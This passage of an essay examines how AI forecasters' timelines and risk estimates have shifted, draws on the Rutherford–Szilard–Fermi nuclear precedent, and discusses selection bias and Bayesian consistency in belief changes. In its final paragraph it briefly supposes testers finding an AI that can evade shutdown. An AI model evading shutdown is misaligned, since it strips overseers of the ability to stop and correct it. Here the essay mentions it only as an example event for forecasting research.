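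Erdil's timeline is still comparatively long, although it has shortened. In a 2025 Metacast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which depended on simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. They expect clever machines to be only one part of a similar transformation. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off a runaway improvement in AI research within three years, using a fixed stock of computers, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

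Denial doesn't explain Erdil's view well. He expects that during 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam platform and fold laundry at roughly human speed, and he agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a plan. His interests would favor a forecast of rapid success, since he co-founded the start-up Mechanize and now does research at Google DeepMind. He is less worried than Kokotajlo about losing control soon, but their different timelines can't fully explain this, because they also disagree about how future AIs would treat people.

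Sam Altman is a better candidate for someone who came to accept superhuman AI as it approached. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that people were close to building digital superintelligence and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". His tone had become much milder as the expected arrival came closer, which fits the experiments in which people grew more accepting of events they expected.

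Altman also runs a company that sells AI, which gives him another reason to sound reassuring. The essay still listed alignment as a problem to solve, so its milder tone may not mean a lower estimate of risk. That tone didn't last across the industry, and Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that warnings from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have recently become more dire. He argues that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, some of these views of danger have persisted through large changes in both timelines and interests.

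Jan Leike seems to have become more hopeful because of what he saw in newer systems. When he resigned in May 2024 from OpenAI, where he had co-led work on controlling superintelligence, he said he was concerned that the company was not on course to get safety right. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. Studying better models could reasonably lower a researcher's estimate of conditional risk, which the view that less time always means more danger leaves out. But Leike's first statement was about one company's priorities and his second was about a technical problem, made while he worked for a competitor. Showing how far he had moved would require his estimates of the same risk on both dates.

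### Moonshine and the conservative assumption

Nuclear energy is the best-known precedent for experts doubting a dangerous technology shortly before it arrived. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Newspapers differed slightly on his wording, but historians accept that he said something very like this.

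According to the popular account, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read the report, was annoyed by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day while waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row. Szilard recalled the street and the traffic light decades later, and no document from 1933 confirms them. Retellings added the "next day". Archives do show that he applied for patents on the idea in 1934 and later assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

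Rutherford also had good technical grounds. In the experiments he knew, physicists fired charged particles at atoms, nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard proposed using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, and finding an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Nobody knew of such an element until after the discovery of fission at the end of 1938, when physicists found that uranium was one.

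Wishful thinking may have contributed to Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". In a 1916 lecture, he had hoped that nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people were living at peace with their neighbours. But the historian John Jenkin has argued that the moonshine remark didn't express Rutherford's full opinion. Rutherford had privately advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on nuclear research because it might one day matter to the country's defence. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford was publicly playing down a possibility he took seriously, rather than believing what he wanted to believe. He died in 1937, before fission was discovered, so nobody can say how he would have reacted to it.

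Szilard's dispute with Enrico Fermi in 1939 is more useful for judging AI forecasts, because the two men could have disagreed even if they had given the same probability. In Szilard's account, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi how likely a uranium chain reaction was. Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when pressed, said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if you may die of it. Bengio quotes Szilard's explanation that Fermi thought "the conservative thing" was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

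Fermi was being conservative as a scientist, who shouldn't assert what the evidence doesn't yet support. Szilard was being conservative in the way an insurer is. On his approach, precautions are worthwhile when:

*probability of the disaster × harm prevented > cost of the precautions*

At 10%, precautions are worth taking if the harm they prevent is more than ten times their cost. Szilard, a refugee who was afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, thought the harm was far greater than that. An observer who heard only Fermi's "remote" and Szilard's "assume that it would happen" could have taken them for a sceptic in denial and an alarmist, though both would have accepted 10%. Some of the disagreement between AI sceptics and people worried about AI may also be about how to respond to a risk whose probability they agree on.

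Only Szilard's account of this survives in such detail, and it makes him look far-sighted. Fermi went to work on the experiments at once, which doesn't look like hiding from a fact. In December 1942 his team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. In 1949 he and Rabi advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light". Ten years of war and weapons research separate the two opinions, so we can't tell from them whether his early caution had also spared him some fear.

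The nuclear energy example is also subject to selection bias. People cite it because the sceptics were wrong, and they rarely mention physicists who correctly dismissed impossible power sources in 1933.

### Why converts are a poor sample

The same selection affects the AI cases. Suppose 1,000 people used to doubt that AGI was near, and that better systems made 100 of them afraid and left 900 calm. If half of the frightened people wrote about it but only 2% of the calm ones did, readers would find 50 essays by frightened people and 18 by calm ones. About three-quarters of the essays would describe becoming afraid, which happened to only a tenth of the people. News outlets are also more likely to report that a famous person has changed their mind than that one has stayed calm.

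Some people who change their minds never say so publicly. In *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy*, Bauer (2026) discusses how hard it is to change one's mind inside an insular group, and the personal consequences for Fukuyama of leaving the neoconservative movement. An AI safety researcher who no longer believes AI is dangerous but hasn't said so would face something similar, as would an engineer at an AI company who has privately come to believe it is. Published cases over-represent people with secure reputations, like Hinton, or loyal readers.

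Other people then simplify these stories when they retell them. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told the BBC this, and that he had been trying to describe how hard it is to question work he had built his identity around. The cases are also less independent than they look, because Bengio drew on Hinton's argument and many of the people who changed their timelines in November 2026 had read the same METR report.

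A changed mind is also what good reasoning looks like, so a single change can't distinguish the two. A series of them can do a little better. People who use all their evidence can't predict which way their next change will go, because if they could, they should already have moved. Their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

*probability now = chance of good news × probability after good news + chance of bad news × probability after bad news*

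Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance might expect next year's results to raise that to 50% or lower it to 30%, with equal probability. If rises and falls were equally likely each time, one person in 32 would have five rises in a row. The statistician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that he was in the process of "shortening my timelines again". One repetition is not unusual, and a period of fast progress will produce runs of rises in many careful people at once. But a forecaster whose predicted date has moved earlier every year since 2020 has probably been reacting too slowly, and so has a sceptic who is surprised by each new model. Slow reactions can come from motivated reasoning or from giving old trends too much weight.

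Large surveys don't rely on famous examples, but they don't show how individuals changed their minds. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the expected date of human-level AI was much earlier than in the previous survey and the median risk estimate was unchanged, but most of the respondents were different. Alexander reports that in the 2024 survey, over half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, close to the 2023 figures. These results don't show the widespread increase in alarm that conversion stories might suggest, but they also can't show whether some researchers became more frightened while others became less so.

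The cleanest comparison would be between how people react and how they predicted they would. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' debate recorded how far particular events by 2030, such as testers finding an AI that can evade shutdown, would move their estimates of the risk. If one of these events occurs, the researchers can ask the same people again. A sceptic who predicted moving from 0.1% to 1% but stays at 0.1% will have to explain why, and so will a concerned participant who predicted lowering their estimate but didn't.
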